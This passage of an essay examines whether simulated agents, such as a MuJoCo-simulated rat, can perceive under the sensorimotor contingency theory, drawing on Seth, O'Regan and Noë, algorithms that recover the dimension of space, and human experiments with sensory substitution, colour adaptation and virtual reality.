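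Seth's essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) uses the governor on a steam engine to show that a device can regulate something without computing anything. The governor has two heavy balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes a valve and slows the engine down. A program that simulates the governor does not regulate an engine. But it would if engineers gave it readings from a speed sensor and let it operate a motorised valve, even if Seth is right that this would be hopelessly inefficient.

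If engineers connected the simulated brain to a robot's camera and motors, it too would control the robot, and it would do the same kind of calculations as before. Whether a simulated controller controls anything therefore depends on what it is connected to. Inside the simulation, the brain is connected to a body that responds to its commands, as the policy was.

Seth would doubt that anyone could copy a brain this well. Some neurons seem to fire to clear waste products, and nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, spreads freely through cell membranes, so a faithful copy might have to include the chemistry of the whole cell. This is a good reason to doubt that the program would behave like a rat's brain, but an unfaithful copy can still control a body, since much simpler policies do.

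Seth holds that simulating a whole brain, in however much detail, would produce consciousness only if computational functionalism were true. Seth also finds a tension in the hope of uploading a mind into such a simulation, because people who think the fine biological detail matters have some reason to doubt that computation is all that matters. If computation is not enough for consciousness, Seth argues, then our being conscious rules out Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our own universe may be a simulation.

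One reply is that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated agent caught in it. Seth attributes versions of this reply to the philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and answers that it assumes what it has to prove, that computation is enough for experience. His objection is fair when applied to feeling wet. But simulated rain can change the readings from simulated skin, and those readings can change what the agent does next, whether or not it feels anything, so this kind of interaction doesn't require a theory of consciousness.

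*The abstraction fallacy* would object even to this. It argues that physical processes are continuous, and that only a being with experience can divide them into the separate, meaningful states that a computation needs. On this account, the voltages are an image of rain only because people interpret them that way. Even if this is true, a different command would have produced different voltages in return, whether or not anyone interpreted them, and the sensorimotor law is about this dependence.

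Someone who accepts the sensorimotor theory can then add that experience is the exercise of mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, and so reach a conclusion about experience without assuming computational functionalism. But Seth points out that some functions, such as digestion, need particular materials. A supporter of the theory could say that perceiving does too, and Noë's later emphasis on living beings moves partway toward that view.

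### The simulator's memory as an outside world

O'Regan and Noë argue that the world serves as its own "external representation". Perceivers can look at it whenever they need a detail, so seeing doesn't require a detailed picture of the world in the brain. We seem to see a whole scene at once because we can see any part of it by moving our eyes. They compare this to a refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door to check.

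The MuJoCo simulator keeps a ball's position in memory while the simulated rat looks away, so the policy doesn't have to store a picture of the ball. The rat can turn its head to see the ball again.

This can be called an outside world even though the ball's position in memory is itself a representation. The representation O'Regan and Noë wanted to do without was a detailed copy of the world inside the perceiver. The numbers in MuJoCo's memory are what the rat finds out about when it looks, not its copy of a ball that exists somewhere else.

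However, the simulator is a poorer memory than the world because it holds less detail. Someone who leans closer to a tree trunk sees cracks in the bark, then moss in the cracks. A simulated rat that approaches a wall soon sees all the detail the programmer put there, and moving closer only enlarges the same pattern.

Another problem is where the agent ends. The boundary depends on what the policy has access to, and the policy receives information about the state x only through its sensory input s. It therefore doesn't matter whether the policy and MuJoCo run on the same computer, since moving MuJoCo to another room would change neither the commands nor the images. The rat's body is also part of x, much as an animal's limbs lie outside its brain.

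This boundary can shift without any change to the hardware. If a programmer gave the policy the ball's coordinates at every step, the rat would no longer have to turn its head to find the ball. The ball's position would then be part of the input and no longer an outside memory.

In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues use a definition of an autonomous agent that makes a similar distinction. Under this definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time to pursue its own agenda and to affect what it will sense later. They apply the definition to software as well as animals.

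The 2001 theory does not specify who or what has to make the boundary, so it does not exclude this one, which engineers drew. A living cell, by contrast, builds and repairs its own boundary, and Seth thinks this difference matters a great deal for consciousness.

### Practising inside predictions

Suppose next that engineers disconnect MuJoCo and let the rat practise in its own learned world simulator, a network trained on the rat's past experience. Agents can practise this way without the computation a physics engine requires.

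Signals still go round a physical loop, but they now come from the agent's own expectations. If the network has wrongly learned that balls float, every ball will float, and the agent can't correct the mistake by pushing them. MuJoCo can be wrong about real mazes but not about the maze in its own memory, which the network only predicts and so can get wrong. The storm objection succeeds here because predicting how the maze would respond is not the same as interacting with it.

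This assumes that the network is part of the agent, which is reasonable if the agent also uses it to plan when MuJoCo is connected. If the network is used only for training, it is more like equipment that the policy practises on, as the learned simulator of the ANYmal robot was. A policy trained this way does interact with something outside itself, although the network may not keep an object's properties steady.

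O'Regan and Noë faced a similar case in 2001, when several commentators raised dreams as a counterexample. Dreamers have vivid experiences while lying still with their eyes shut, so the brain seems to produce experience on its own. O'Regan and Noë replied that their theory requires knowledge of the sensorimotor laws, not actual movement, and that dreamers have this knowledge. They accepted that brain activity is enough to produce dream experiences.

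O'Regan and Noë added that dreams are unstable. The dream researcher Stephen LaBerge had told them that the writing on a sign in a dream is different each time the dreamer looks at it. They attributed this to the absence of a real sign to keep the writing the same. They predicted that dreams would differ systematically from waking experience because dreamers can't look around and check, and can "only dream that they can do this", but admitted that they could not yet establish this.

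The reply about dreams makes the storm objection less important. If a dreamer can have visual experience without interacting with anything, the lack of a real interaction doesn't by itself rule out experience, though it does rule out perceiving, which on the 2001 account involves exploring an environment. A rat that practises on its own predictions would, like a dreamer, perceive nothing but might have experiences.

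The comparison has limits. O'Regan and Noë say that a paralysed person can see provided they once had some control over what reached their eyes. Dreamers have usually had years of such control, and a rat that collected its own training data in MuJoCo has had it too. But a policy that has only acted on predictions has never affected anything outside the agent. In their 2001 reply, O'Regan and Noë don't say whether control over predicted input would be enough.

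Better predictions would not turn practice into perceiving either. Even if the network became so good that the writing on a sign never changed, the rat still could not discover that it had been wrong about what was written on it.

### What a virtual body can replace

Chalmers argues that if a mind needs a body, virtual perception and action can be enough, because a virtual body can support a mind as a physical one does. He also holds that virtual objects are real objects made of data, but the argument about bodies doesn't require this, since the rat's input depends on its commands whether or not we call the ball real. *Diverse Intelligence*, a reply to Seth, also argues for a broader understanding of embodiment that includes "unconventional spaces".

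The sensorimotor theory gives Chalmers some support. On this theory, a body contributes a set of lawful links between what the agent does and what it senses next, and a simulated body can provide them. The argument works for the rat connected to MuJoCo, and for a simulated brain if it really controls the body. It does not work for a rat that practises on its own predictions, because that rat has virtual input and output but nothing to perceive.

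Kugele and colleagues make the opposing case, though about a slightly different subject, the simulated humans that some researchers build to learn about real ones. They object that this approach works only if the simulated humans resemble us in five respects: how their minds control what they do, their environment and bodily experience, their evolutionary and personal history, their culture, and their institutions. Researchers must either simulate everything or show that what they left out makes no difference, and Kugele and colleagues think nobody can do either at present.

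Kugele and colleagues' evidence about environments and bodies is the most relevant to the sensorimotor theory. They cite a survey of 82 roboticists, many of whom saw a significant gap between simulators and reality. Human skin has four kinds of receptor for pressure and stretching, while most simulated environments provide little besides vision. Kugele and colleagues think even a tick's world is richer than most of these environments, since a tick can sense touch, smell, temperature, humidity and light.

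They illustrate the general problem with a nineteenth-century pocket watch. A programmer could observe how fast the hands turn and write a few lines of code that draw a perfect copy on a screen. The copy would be useless for learning how the watch works, because it would keep running if nobody wound it and would not be affected by heat or a magnet. But it would still tell the time. Similarly, a simulated rat may interact with its maze even if it teaches us little about real rats.

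Kugele and colleagues do not deny this. They accept that adequate virtual humans may be possible in theory, and one of their proposals is to place software agents in naturalistic virtual environments and judge them by how well they adapt, which assumes that such agents can sense and act. Their objection counts against Chalmers only if a virtual body must give its owner a human range of experience. A simulated rat with few senses has fewer sensorimotor laws to master, but the same is true of a tick, which uses only three kinds of stimulus to find its host.

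## Simulated organisms that discover space from their own movements

Programmers choose the laws of a simulated world, unlike the laws of optics, which nobody chose. To see whether this matters to the sensorimotor theory, we can ask what an agent can learn from the laws of its world, and whether any of that depends on who or what made them. O'Regan and several colleagues worked out part of the answer mathematically and tested it on simulated organisms.

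### Scrambled signals

The main idea already appears in O'Regan and Noë's argument that moving the eye along a straight line leaves its input unchanged, even if the optic nerve is scrambled. Suppose four receptors in a column across the line read 2, 9, 9, 2. These readings stay the same as the eye moves along the line, but change to 9, 9, 2, 2 if it moves off the line by the width of one receptor.

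If the receptors are rewired so that the third reading comes first, followed by the first, fourth and second, the original readings become 9, 2, 2, 9. They stay the same after the movement along the line and become 2, 9, 2, 9 after the movement off it. The rewiring changes the order of the readings but not which of the two movements alters them.

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, gave this idea a general form. Let φ(M, E) be the input that an organism receives when its motor output is M and its surroundings are in state E. This is the sensorimotor law again, simplified for an organism that responds instantly. Some changes to M and E together leave the input exactly as it was, as when a lamp and the eye looking at it both move a metre to the left. Call the set of all such changes Γ(φ). For any two laws,

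Γ(φ₁) = Γ(φ₂) if and only if φ₁ = h ∘ φ₂

for some reversible recoding h. If the inputs of two organisms differ only in format, the same changes go unnoticed by both. Philipona and colleagues add that nothing else about a sensorimotor law is independent of format. They give the example of a light meter of unknown make in a world with a single lamp. The readings depend on the meter, but any meter gives equal readings at equal distances from the lamp.

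The recoding has to be reversible, so the result does not cover sensors that lose information. If a renderer draws red and green things in the same grey, no rule can recover the difference.

### Counting the movements that cancel out

In 1895, the mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how a brain that had only its nerve signals could arrive at the idea of space. He noticed that we can undo some changes in our sensory input by moving. If a ball rolls a metre away, we can restore the original view by walking a metre after it, but walking can't restore it if the ball turns from red to blue. Poincaré traced our idea of space to the changes that we can undo this way.

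Philipona, O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal turned the discovery of space into a calculation in *Is there something out there?* (2003). Their simulated organism has arbitrary connections to its sensors and muscles and starts with no information about its body or about space. It has to find the dimension of "what the organism will call physical space" from its inputs and outputs alone.

The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation*, written for a later re-implementation, sets out the steps. The organism first keeps its motor command constant while its surroundings change. Any input that stays the same must concern the body alone, such as the angle of a joint, and the organism ignores it from then on. It then makes small random movements in still surroundings and finds p, the number of independent ways the remaining input varies. If it can only turn an eye sideways and up, p is 2, because every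 diagonal turn is a mixture of the two. The organism repeats the count while it keeps still and the surroundings move, which gives e, and again while both move, which gives b.

If the body and the surroundings affected the input in entirely different ways, b would equal p + e. It falls short when both can produce the same sensory change, and the shortfall is

d = p + e − b

When the surroundings produce a change of this kind, the body can cancel it by producing the opposite change. So d is the number of independent movements that can compensate for each other.

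In a simple example, an eye can slide along a rail and close its lid, and it faces a lamp that can slide along the same rail. The eye has enough receptors to tell a distant lamp from a dimmed one, so sliding and closing the lid change its input in different ways, and p is 2. The lamp can only slide, so e is 1. When both move, the input still varies in only two ways, because the lamp looks the same whether it slides away from the eye or the eye backs away from it. So b is 2 and d = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, where the one compensable movement is sliding along the rail.

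Philipona and colleagues did the same for a virtual rat, which consists of a head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers in a world of nine light sources. The algorithm receives the signals from its 90 sensors as 300 numbers, each a random mixture of all 90. Another random mixture turns the algorithm's 300 outputs into 16 controls. Six set the position and orientation of the head, and each eye has five more, with three for its direction, one for its pupil and one for its eyelids.

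In still surroundings, the algorithm found that the input varied in 14 ways. This is two fewer than the number of controls, because widening a pupil and opening the eyelids both simply let in more light. With the rat still, the algorithm found 27 ways, since each of the nine sources can move in three directions. When it pooled the two sets of variations, only 35 of the 41 were independent, so

d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6

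Six is the right answer for three-dimensional space because a rigid object can move in six independent ways. It can slide forwards, sideways or up, and it can turn about each of those three directions. If all nine sources slide a centimetre to the left together, the rat can restore its input by sliding its head the same way, but no movement will restore it if only one source slides. The count would be three on a flat surface (two slides and one turn) and ten in four-dimensional space.

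The algorithm also found the motor commands that produce the six movements. Random commands moved the head while swivelling the eyes and opening and closing the lids. The commands it found moved the head as a rigid whole, although the algorithm had no information that there was a head.

### What the count leaves open

The number d does not always identify a space. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head that could turn but not travel. Turning the head and its two eyes gave 9 dimensions, moving three lamps on a sphere around it gave 6, and doing both together gave 12. So d = 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, the same as for an object that slides and turns on a tabletop.

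To tell sliding from turning, an organism has to find out whether the order of its movements matters. Two slides on a tabletop lead to the same place in either order, but turning a head about two different axes leaves it facing different ways depending on which turn came first. The virtual rat did not yet test for order, so it could not make the distinction, though Philipona and colleagues wrote that their first experiments on the problem were succeeding.

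The method is also sensitive to the size of the agent's movements. Laflaquière and colleagues found that the standard way of counting dimensions worked well when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree, and got steadily worse with larger ones. A turn that small would leave almost any image of 64 by 64 pixels unchanged, so the 2019 simulated rat could not use movements this small. A method designed for larger movements never found the expected 9 or 12 dimensions, and found the expected 6 only about 40% of the time. The researchers proposed that the agent adjust its movements so that its data spread more evenly. The source code from the Neurorobotics Project includes a sample run for an organism with two eyes and three lamps, which should give 12 + 9 − 15 = 6 but gives 10 + 5 − 11 = 4. The laws contain the structure of space, but these results are poor evidence that an ordinary agent could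 extract it by counting dimensions.

What an organism finds also depends on its body. The Neurorobotics Project's *Organism #3* controls its pupils and lives among lamps of varying brightness. When a lamp brightens, the organism can restore its input by narrowing its pupils, so brightness should add a seventh dimension to the six of space. The virtual rat also controlled its pupils but found six dimensions, because its lamps never changed in brightness. *Discovering space* (2018) points out that an agent's hardware does not affect the structure of external space, but that an agent with limited movement may recover only part of it.

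### A space made of sound

Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, ask what a world must be like for an agent to develop a notion of space. Their simplest agent has one light sensor, which a muscle slides back and forth inside its body. The agent senses the state of the muscle but has no measure of distance.

Suppose the muscle signal is 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 when the sensor is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres along. If the whole scene shifts by 1 centimetre, the light the agent previously found at muscle signal 0 is now at 1, and the light it found at 1, 4 and 9 is now at 4, 9 and 16. The agent can store these pairs as a table. The same table works for any 1-centimetre shift, whatever the scene contains, which gives the agent a notion of displacement that is separate from the things displaced.

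A more complex simulated agent, with nine light sensors on a sliding square retina, learned 8,281 such tables. It could then recognise the same displacement in a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. It could also tell whether it had jumped or the circle in front of it had stretched, and recognise that routes with two, three or four legs ended in the same place.

Terekhov and O'Regan then drop the assumption that space exists and keep only the conditions the construction needs. The agent must be able to act on some variable that determines its input, and its sense of its own body must indicate that variable unambiguously. Changes that the agent can compensate for must also happen often enough. These changes must work the same way whatever the surroundings contain and must form a mathematical group, so that any two in succession amount to a change of the same kind and each can be reversed.

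The surroundings also need enough variety, because an agent can't learn about a displacement that doesn't change its input. Terekhov and O'Regan compare this to an experiment in which kittens that grew up seeing only vertical stripes could not see horizontal objects move. As with the cataract patients, though, the early deprivation may have altered the kittens' visual cortex.

A world can meet all these conditions without anything in it moving from place to place. Terekhov and O'Regan describe an agent that is a single hair cell in a world of continuous musical notes. It can stiffen or loosen the cell, which changes the pitch the cell responds to most. When a chord moves up by some interval, the agent can compensate by stiffening the cell to match, and the same adjustment works for any chord that moves by that interval. The agent therefore treats transposition as displacement and the musical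 scale as the medium in which things move, so it would perceive a piece of music roughly as we perceive a silent film.

Terekhov and O'Regan call this a "false notion of space" because it corresponds to pitch and not to physical space. The notion is false only about the room the hair-cell agent is in. It is accurate about the things the agent deals with, and the agent can find a transposed chord again. A simulated rat's notion of space would be false in the same way, since its maze is not laid out in the room where the computer stands. It would still be correct about the maze, because MuJoCo computes the maze's distances by ordinary geometry.

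The two also suggest that there may be no physical space at all, and that our impression of it may be an oversimplification. Their agents lend little support to this, because if an agent would form the same notion of space whether or not space existed, forming it is not evidence either way.

### Space as a by-product of prediction

These organisms looked for compensating movements because their designers, who had read Poincaré, programmed them to. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, removed much of this guidance. They trained a neural network only to predict the next input from the current input, the current posture and the next posture. To do this, the network converts each posture into three numbers. The only requirement on these numbers was that they be useful for the prediction. The researchers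 then compared the numbers with the sensor's true positions, which the network never received.

The researchers used two simulated agents. One explored a grid and could bring its sensor to each square with five different postures. The other was a three-segment arm that moved a 16-by-16-pixel camera around a room full of random objects. Each agent was trained 50 times under each of three conditions.

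In the first condition, the surroundings moved during every step. The network could not predict its input, and in the grid world the three numbers it gave each posture had no orderly relation to the sensor's position. In the second condition, the surroundings stayed still, and the network gave similar numbers to postures that brought the sensor to nearby positions, even if the postures were very different. In the third, the surroundings stayed still during each step but moved between steps, and the numbers also came to reflect relative distances.

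To learn distances, the agent needs the room to move, because in a still room it cannot compare a step at one end of its reach with a step at the other. If the room shifts, the agent can find the same two views again in a different part of its reach. The camera must travel as far between them as it did before, although the arm now uses different joint movements.

The walls limited what the camera could see from each arm posture. With the arm stretched out to the right, for example, the camera never reached the far left of the room. This limit let the network form a rough map even in the first condition. When the room stayed still, the network could give the same numbers to places that looked alike, which distorted the map.

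Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz show that a learner can acquire spatial structure without looking for it, which brings the result closer to how engineers train simulated agents. But they needed the true positions to recognise the map, and they did not test whether the agent could use it for anything except prediction. In related work, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) recovered a different spatial structure, with the shape of a plane combined with a circle, which matches a retina's position on a flat surface and the direction it faces. *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration* (2020) continues this line of research.

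### Who or what makes the laws

None of these methods uses information about what produces the input. If a metal head among real lamps had the same sensorimotor law as the virtual rat, the algorithm would do the same calculation and get 6 again. Philipona and colleagues say the algorithm found the Euclidean space "implicit in the equations describing the physics of the simulated world". They counted this as a success even though they had written those equations themselves.

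Under sensorimotor contingency theory, mastering a law can count as perceiving even if the law does not come from nature, because the theory defines the laws only by how input depends on movement. In O'Regan and Noë's Titanic example, engineers built the vessel's controls and a sea monster rewired them, but it would be strange to say that the crew can therefore no longer explore the wreck. A programmer can change a simulated world's laws overnight, much as an optician can change the laws relating a person's movements to what they see.

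*Is there something out there?* uses its simulated organism to support a hypothesis about biological brains, much as meteorologists test theories of storms on simulated storms. O'Regan's use of simulated organisms therefore does not mean that he thought they perceived anything. The organism does calculate the dimension of its space, just as a simulated calculator really adds, but none of the experiments tested whether it experiences that space. Terekhov and O'Regan come closest to claiming that an agent experiences space when they write that theirs gains "the percept of space as an unchanging medium". But they measured how well it told displacements from deformations, and they put "understand" in quotation marks when they applied it to the agent.

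It is unclear whether the virtual rat has mastery. Its algorithm recovers the structure of its sensorimotor environment, whose laws *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2025) calls constraints, but it recovers no habits of acting. O'Regan and Noë also say that mastery makes sense only in relation to a system's behaviour and purpose in its usual setting. For example, a missile guidance system turned into a fairground ride might have to master a different set of laws, because it would need to make frightening lunges. The virtual rat has no task, so there is no standard for judging whether it has mastered the laws whose structure its algorithm found.

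## Human experiments in which a device or computer sets the laws

Unlike the virtual rat, which could not report whether it experienced the space it measured, people can describe what they perceive. Researchers have used cameras, coloured screens and virtual reality to change the laws that link people's movements to their sensations. If perception follows these altered laws, then the laws it depends on do not have to be natural.

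### A camera connected to the skin

In the late 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues fitted the back of a dentist's chair with 400 small vibrators in a 20-by-20 grid. A television camera controlled them, so an object in front of the camera produced a vibrating pattern of roughly the same shape on the sitter's back. Blind people learned to recognise simple shapes this way and, with more practice, everyday objects such as a telephone.

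Users described vibrations on their backs while the camera stayed still or someone else moved it, but they began to describe objects in front of them once they could move it themselves. When an experimenter zoomed the lens in without warning, one user lurched backwards as if something were approaching, although the vibrators were behind them.

O'Regan and Noë count such devices as evidence for their theory. The chair replaces the eye and so sets new apparatus laws, but ordinary light and geometry still determine how the image of a telephone changes as the camera moves around it. Users could therefore rely on some of the object laws of vision, even though the signals came through their skin.

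However, controlling the camera also gives users information. Someone who turns it left knows which way it turned and can turn it back to look again. A fairer test would give two people the same signals and let only one control what comes next. Blackmore (2001), in *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, proposed this for ordinary sight. One person would explore a scene by moving their eyes, and a second would receive the same changing images however their own eyes moved. Blackmore took the theory to predict that the second person would be blind.

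This prediction is probably too strong, because O'Regan and Noë allow that past control is enough for a paralysed person to see, and an adult in Blackmore's experiment would have had years of such control. The theory more plausibly predicts that losing control would measurably impair seeing.

Blackmore also suggested goggles that scramble the whole image. Wearers would see only noise at first, but on Blackmore's reading of the theory, they should learn to see again as easily as people adapt to goggles that turn everything upside down. The result about scrambled signals in the previous section only partly supports this, because a brain that expects neighbouring points of an image to arrive together might need far longer to find the laws.

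### Colours that depend on eye movements

Normally, an object's colour is unrelated to the direction the eye moves to reach it. Bompas and O'Regan (2006), in *More evidence for sensorimotor adaptation in color perception*, created a link between the two. For 40 minutes, participants looked back and forth between a red patch on the left of a screen and a green patch on the right. They were then shown a yellow patch on each side. For the two to look the same, the left one had to be slightly redder and the right one slightly greener. The participants' colour vision had shifted in the direction that would cancel the link between eye movement and colour.

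The effect did not appear when people kept their eyes still during the 40 minutes, so tired receptors in one part of the retina can't explain it. In a further experiment, the effect depended on eye movement rather than where the eyes were pointing. Bompas and O'Regan also tried spectacles that were blue on the left and yellow on the right, which changed people's colour judgements in about 40 minutes too.

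The size of the effect in the 2006 results was hard to judge, because equal distances on the colour scale used don't correspond to equal differences in appearance. Richters and Eskew (2009), in *Quantifying the effect of natural and arbitrary sensorimotor contingencies on chromatic judgments*, repeated the experiment with a better measure. Before and after a learning phase of 400 trials, they showed people two spots in succession and asked whether the second was redder or greener. They expressed the shift as a fraction of the natural scatter in each person's answers.

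| People | What the computer linked | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Red with leftward eye movements, green with rightward | 0.39 |
| 10 | Green with leftward eye movements, red with rightward | 0.40 |
| 7 | Blue with upward eye movements, yellow with downward | 0.55 |
| 15 | Red and green with high and low tones, eyes still | 0.03 |

The shifts in the first three rows all went against the learned colour, as in 2006. For someone equally likely to call the second of two spots redder or greener, a shift of 0.39 would raise the share of one answer from 50% to about 65%. That shift is roughly twice the smallest red-green difference that highly practised observers can detect in small spots. Richters and Eskew consider it large for a single session, because the participants had spent their lives learning that colour does not depend on sideways eye movements.

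The screen was very slightly redder on the left, and this biased participants' answers before they had learned anything. In the first group, practice might have removed that bias, which would have looked like learning. But practice alone would not push answers further from neutral, as happened in the group with the colours reversed.

The experiment with tones supports the idea that movement matters. Participants heard about 1,000 tones, each paired with a coloured spot, and their colour judgements didn't change. The comparison isn't perfect, because these spots all appeared in the middle of the screen, while the others appeared in two places.

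Richters and Eskew also looked for the effect of a natural law. People who look up outdoors often see blue sky, so a lifetime of doing so should make a neutral spot look slightly yellow after an upward eye movement. Before any training, the seven participants in the blue and yellow experiment showed the opposite bias. Looking up may not be linked strongly enough to seeing blue in Boston, where the study took place, and many indoor lights are yellowish and overhead. But the result makes it harder to argue that people's colour experience reflects every regularity they have encountered.

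Bompas, Powell and Sumner (2013) report in *Systematic biases in adult color perception persist despite lifelong information* that adults keep certain colour biases even though their everyday experience contains enough information to correct them. Exposure to a sensorimotor law therefore does not guarantee that someone will master it, whether nature or a computer sets the law.

### Virtual objects hidden from awareness

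In *Sensorimotor contingency modulates breakthrough of virtual 3D objects*, Suzuki, Schwartzman and colleagues (2019) used a virtual reality headset to test whether control over an unfamiliar object affects how soon people become aware of it. They showed the object to one eye and a rapidly changing pattern to the other. The pattern temporarily suppresses awareness of the object, and the time until the object becomes visible is called its breakthrough time.

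Participants turned the virtual objects with three interlocking cogs. In some trials the object followed their movements live, and in others it followed a recording. The researchers also varied whether the object turned the normal way or the opposite way. Objects under live control broke through sooner than replayed ones, but reversing the direction made no difference. In another experiment, people handled the objects more freely with a motion tracker and categorized them. Live control again led to faster breakthrough.

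The replay condition resembles Blackmore's test, though it removed control over only one object. Participants still saw the replayed objects, but later, which counts against the strong prediction of blindness. The result for reversed objects is harder to interpret because an object that turns the wrong way still obeys a sensorimotor law. Its motion, unlike a recording's, depends on what the person does. Suzuki and colleagues therefore have good evidence that such dependence matters, but not that people needed to master a particular law.

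A follow-up, *Investigating the role of sensorimotor spatial dependencies in shaping conscious access* (2025), tested this more directly. People learned to control visible virtual objects that moved in the normal direction, in the opposite direction, at right angles to it, or at random. They then had to detect the same kinds of object, now stationary, behind the flashing pattern. The researchers expected people to see the objects with learnable laws sooner than the random ones. They found no significant differences, and people who had learned to control an object better did not see it sooner either.

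The researchers note that even the random objects moved only when the participant did, and this basic dependence may have hidden any effect of the finer laws. A defender of the theory might add that nobody was moving the objects during the detection task. But O'Regan and Noë explain how a still hand can feel a bottle by readiness alone, so it is disappointing that learning how an object moves had no effect here.

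Experiments with arbitrary links between actions and images have given mixed results. In *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience*, Skora, Seth and Scott (2021) taught people to press a key with the index finger when they saw one abstract shape and with the little finger when they saw another. After 120 practice trials, the shapes appeared behind a flashing pattern while participants held one of the two fingers ready. In the first experiment, with data from 49 people, it made no difference whether the finger matched the shape. In the second, with 55 people, the required finger varied from trial to trial, and shapes that matched the finger became visible sooner. The combined data from both experiments favoured a real effect.

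As Skora and colleagues acknowledge, these links run in the opposite direction from a sensorimotor law, because people moved in response to the shape and did not cause it to appear. Breakthrough time is also an indirect measure. It depends on when someone responds, and it can show how soon something becomes visible but not whether it looks different.

### Impossible places and impossible surfaces

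A programmer can also build a world that could not physically exist. Slater and Sanchez-Vives (2022), in *Is Consciousness First in Virtual Reality?*, distinguish strange events in a virtual world from the laws by which people perceive them. People accept a whale swimming through the air between buildings, as long as they can still look around it in the usual way. But if they lean closer to an object and see only larger pixels, an ordinary sensorimotor law no longer holds.

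Virtual reality can also replace those laws. Slater and Sanchez-Vives mention a work by the artist Char Davies in which people move through the virtual world by breathing. The two researchers expect unfamiliar laws to take longer to learn but think the resulting experience could eventually be as vivid as ordinary life. Experiments have so far tested only parts of this conjecture.

In *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), the psychologist William Warren and colleagues had people walk through a virtual hedge maze with two "wormholes". Each wormhole instantly moved anyone who entered it to another part of the maze and rotated them, while the view ahead continued smoothly. No consistent flat map of such a maze is possible. Participants learned where eight objects were from a home position and then had to take shortcuts between them.

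Participants preferred the shorter routes through the wormholes, and the wormholes also distorted their shortcuts. Their headings were off by an average of 37 degrees in one experiment and 41 in another, close to the 45 degrees expected if they had treated the wormhole routes as ordinary paths. None noticed that the layout was impossible.

At each step, the hedges grew and shifted in the image as they would in a real garden. The maze was impossible only when someone combined many steps into a single layout. Participants found their way without such a layout, so an agent might also master a simulated world whose parts don't fit together. But the experiment is better evidence about navigation than about experience, because the maze changed where people thought things were without making anything look strange to them.

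Peveri, Barban and colleagues (2025), in *Depth perception changes following adaptation to cue-dependent invariants*, used a game engine to draw flat surfaces with conflicting cues to their slant. For example, the texture might indicate a slant of 40 degrees while the difference between the two eyes' images indicated 10. People normally perceive a slant between the two, and the researchers measured how much weight each person gave to each cue.

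The analysis covered 29 people in three groups. One group used a joystick to tilt a surface whose two slant cues moved together but always differed by a fixed amount. They did this for 24 trials of 40 seconds, 16 minutes in total, with no feedback on their accuracy. In the other two groups, the joystick moved only one cue while the other stayed fixed. Afterwards, the people who had moved both cues relied more on texture for all 18 combinations of slant and direction tested. Those who had moved only one cue showed no consistent change.

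A computed surface with no natural counterpart therefore changed how people later judged stationary surfaces. They seem to have learned the constant disagreement. However, all three groups controlled the joystick themselves, so the experiment can't show whether watching a recording of the same moving surface would have had the same effect.

### Mastery or recalibration

A simpler explanation for many of these results is that the brain constantly adjusts its estimates of the world, and people's movements might merely be cues for which adjustment to apply. In *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color*, Li, Tregillus and colleagues studied eleven people who wore bright red glasses. The red tint fades as vision adapts, and this requires no special link between colour and eye movement. Richters and Eskew note that their effect goes in the same direction as ordinary colour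 adaptation. On this view, the brain learned to correct for red when the eyes moved left and for green when they moved right.

Peveri and colleagues similarly describe their result as a change in how much weight the brain gives each cue. This fits the input-output picture that Noë rejects. On that picture, the joystick would help train the brain's estimate of the surface but would not be part of seeing it.

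A defender of the sensorimotor theory can reasonably reply that recalibrating to a new law is just how a brain masters it. But then the experiments can't decide whether experience consists in exercising a sensorimotor skill, as the theory claims, or in some internal state that the skill helps to adjust. Both accounts predict that colour judgements will change after 40 minutes of eye movements.

Longer exposure doesn't clearly settle the matter. Two people spent about a week with equipment that rotated the colours of everything they saw, one wearing it for several hours a day and the other continuously. At first, colours seemed to change whenever the lighting did. Both people adapted until colours looked stable again, but tomatoes still looked blue. An opponent of the theory could say that the two had learned the new laws without their experience of colour changing. O'Regan could answer that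 the equipment had given tomatoes laws closer to those of blue things, so they should look blue.

The two accounts agree that the brain adjusts to the pattern in its input, even if the pattern comes from a coloured screen or a games engine. The theory holds that the source of the laws does not matter, so a simulator could supply them. This claim has some support from human perception, as well as from the simulated organisms that discovered space.

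### What people bring to a virtual world

Wright (2026), in *Functional sufficiency in VR*, argues that embodiment in virtual reality depends on keeping the loop of perception and action intact, not on copying the body's anatomy. In several studies where people saw a virtual world through their character's eyes, their sense of embodiment did not depend on whether they moved by walking, by joystick or by other means. When they saw their character from outside, however, swinging their arms to move gave a stronger sense of embodiment than using a joystick or tilting their heads. People may also respond to a virtual limb as their own, and *Human bodies in virtual worlds* (2025) reports that changing the limb's alignment or the viewpoint altered such responses in five of seven experiments.

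But the people in these studies already had bodies. Someone who pushes a joystick to walk through a virtual shop still feels their hand on the stick, keeps their balance and moves their eyes across the display in the usual way. The computer changes some of the laws linking their movements to what they sense but leaves most of them unchanged, whereas it sets all of them for a simulated rat.

Participants also have a lifetime of experience perceiving under natural laws. Even the people blind from birth who used Bach-y-Rita's chair had spent years touching things and moving around them. People may be able to extend their perception to a computed law only because they first learned to perceive under natural ones. Experiments with adults can't rule this out, since nobody has grown up with only computed laws.

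Seth worked on the virtual-object experiments with Suzuki and on the later ones with Skora. He can accept their results and still doubt that computers could be conscious, because in all of these experiments the signals reached a living brain. Slater and Sanchez-Vives suggest that once light from a virtual flower enters the eye, perception can proceed as it would for a real flower. This explains why a virtual flower can affect human experience, but the simulated rat has no living eye or brain.

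## Testing whether the agent has mastered the laws

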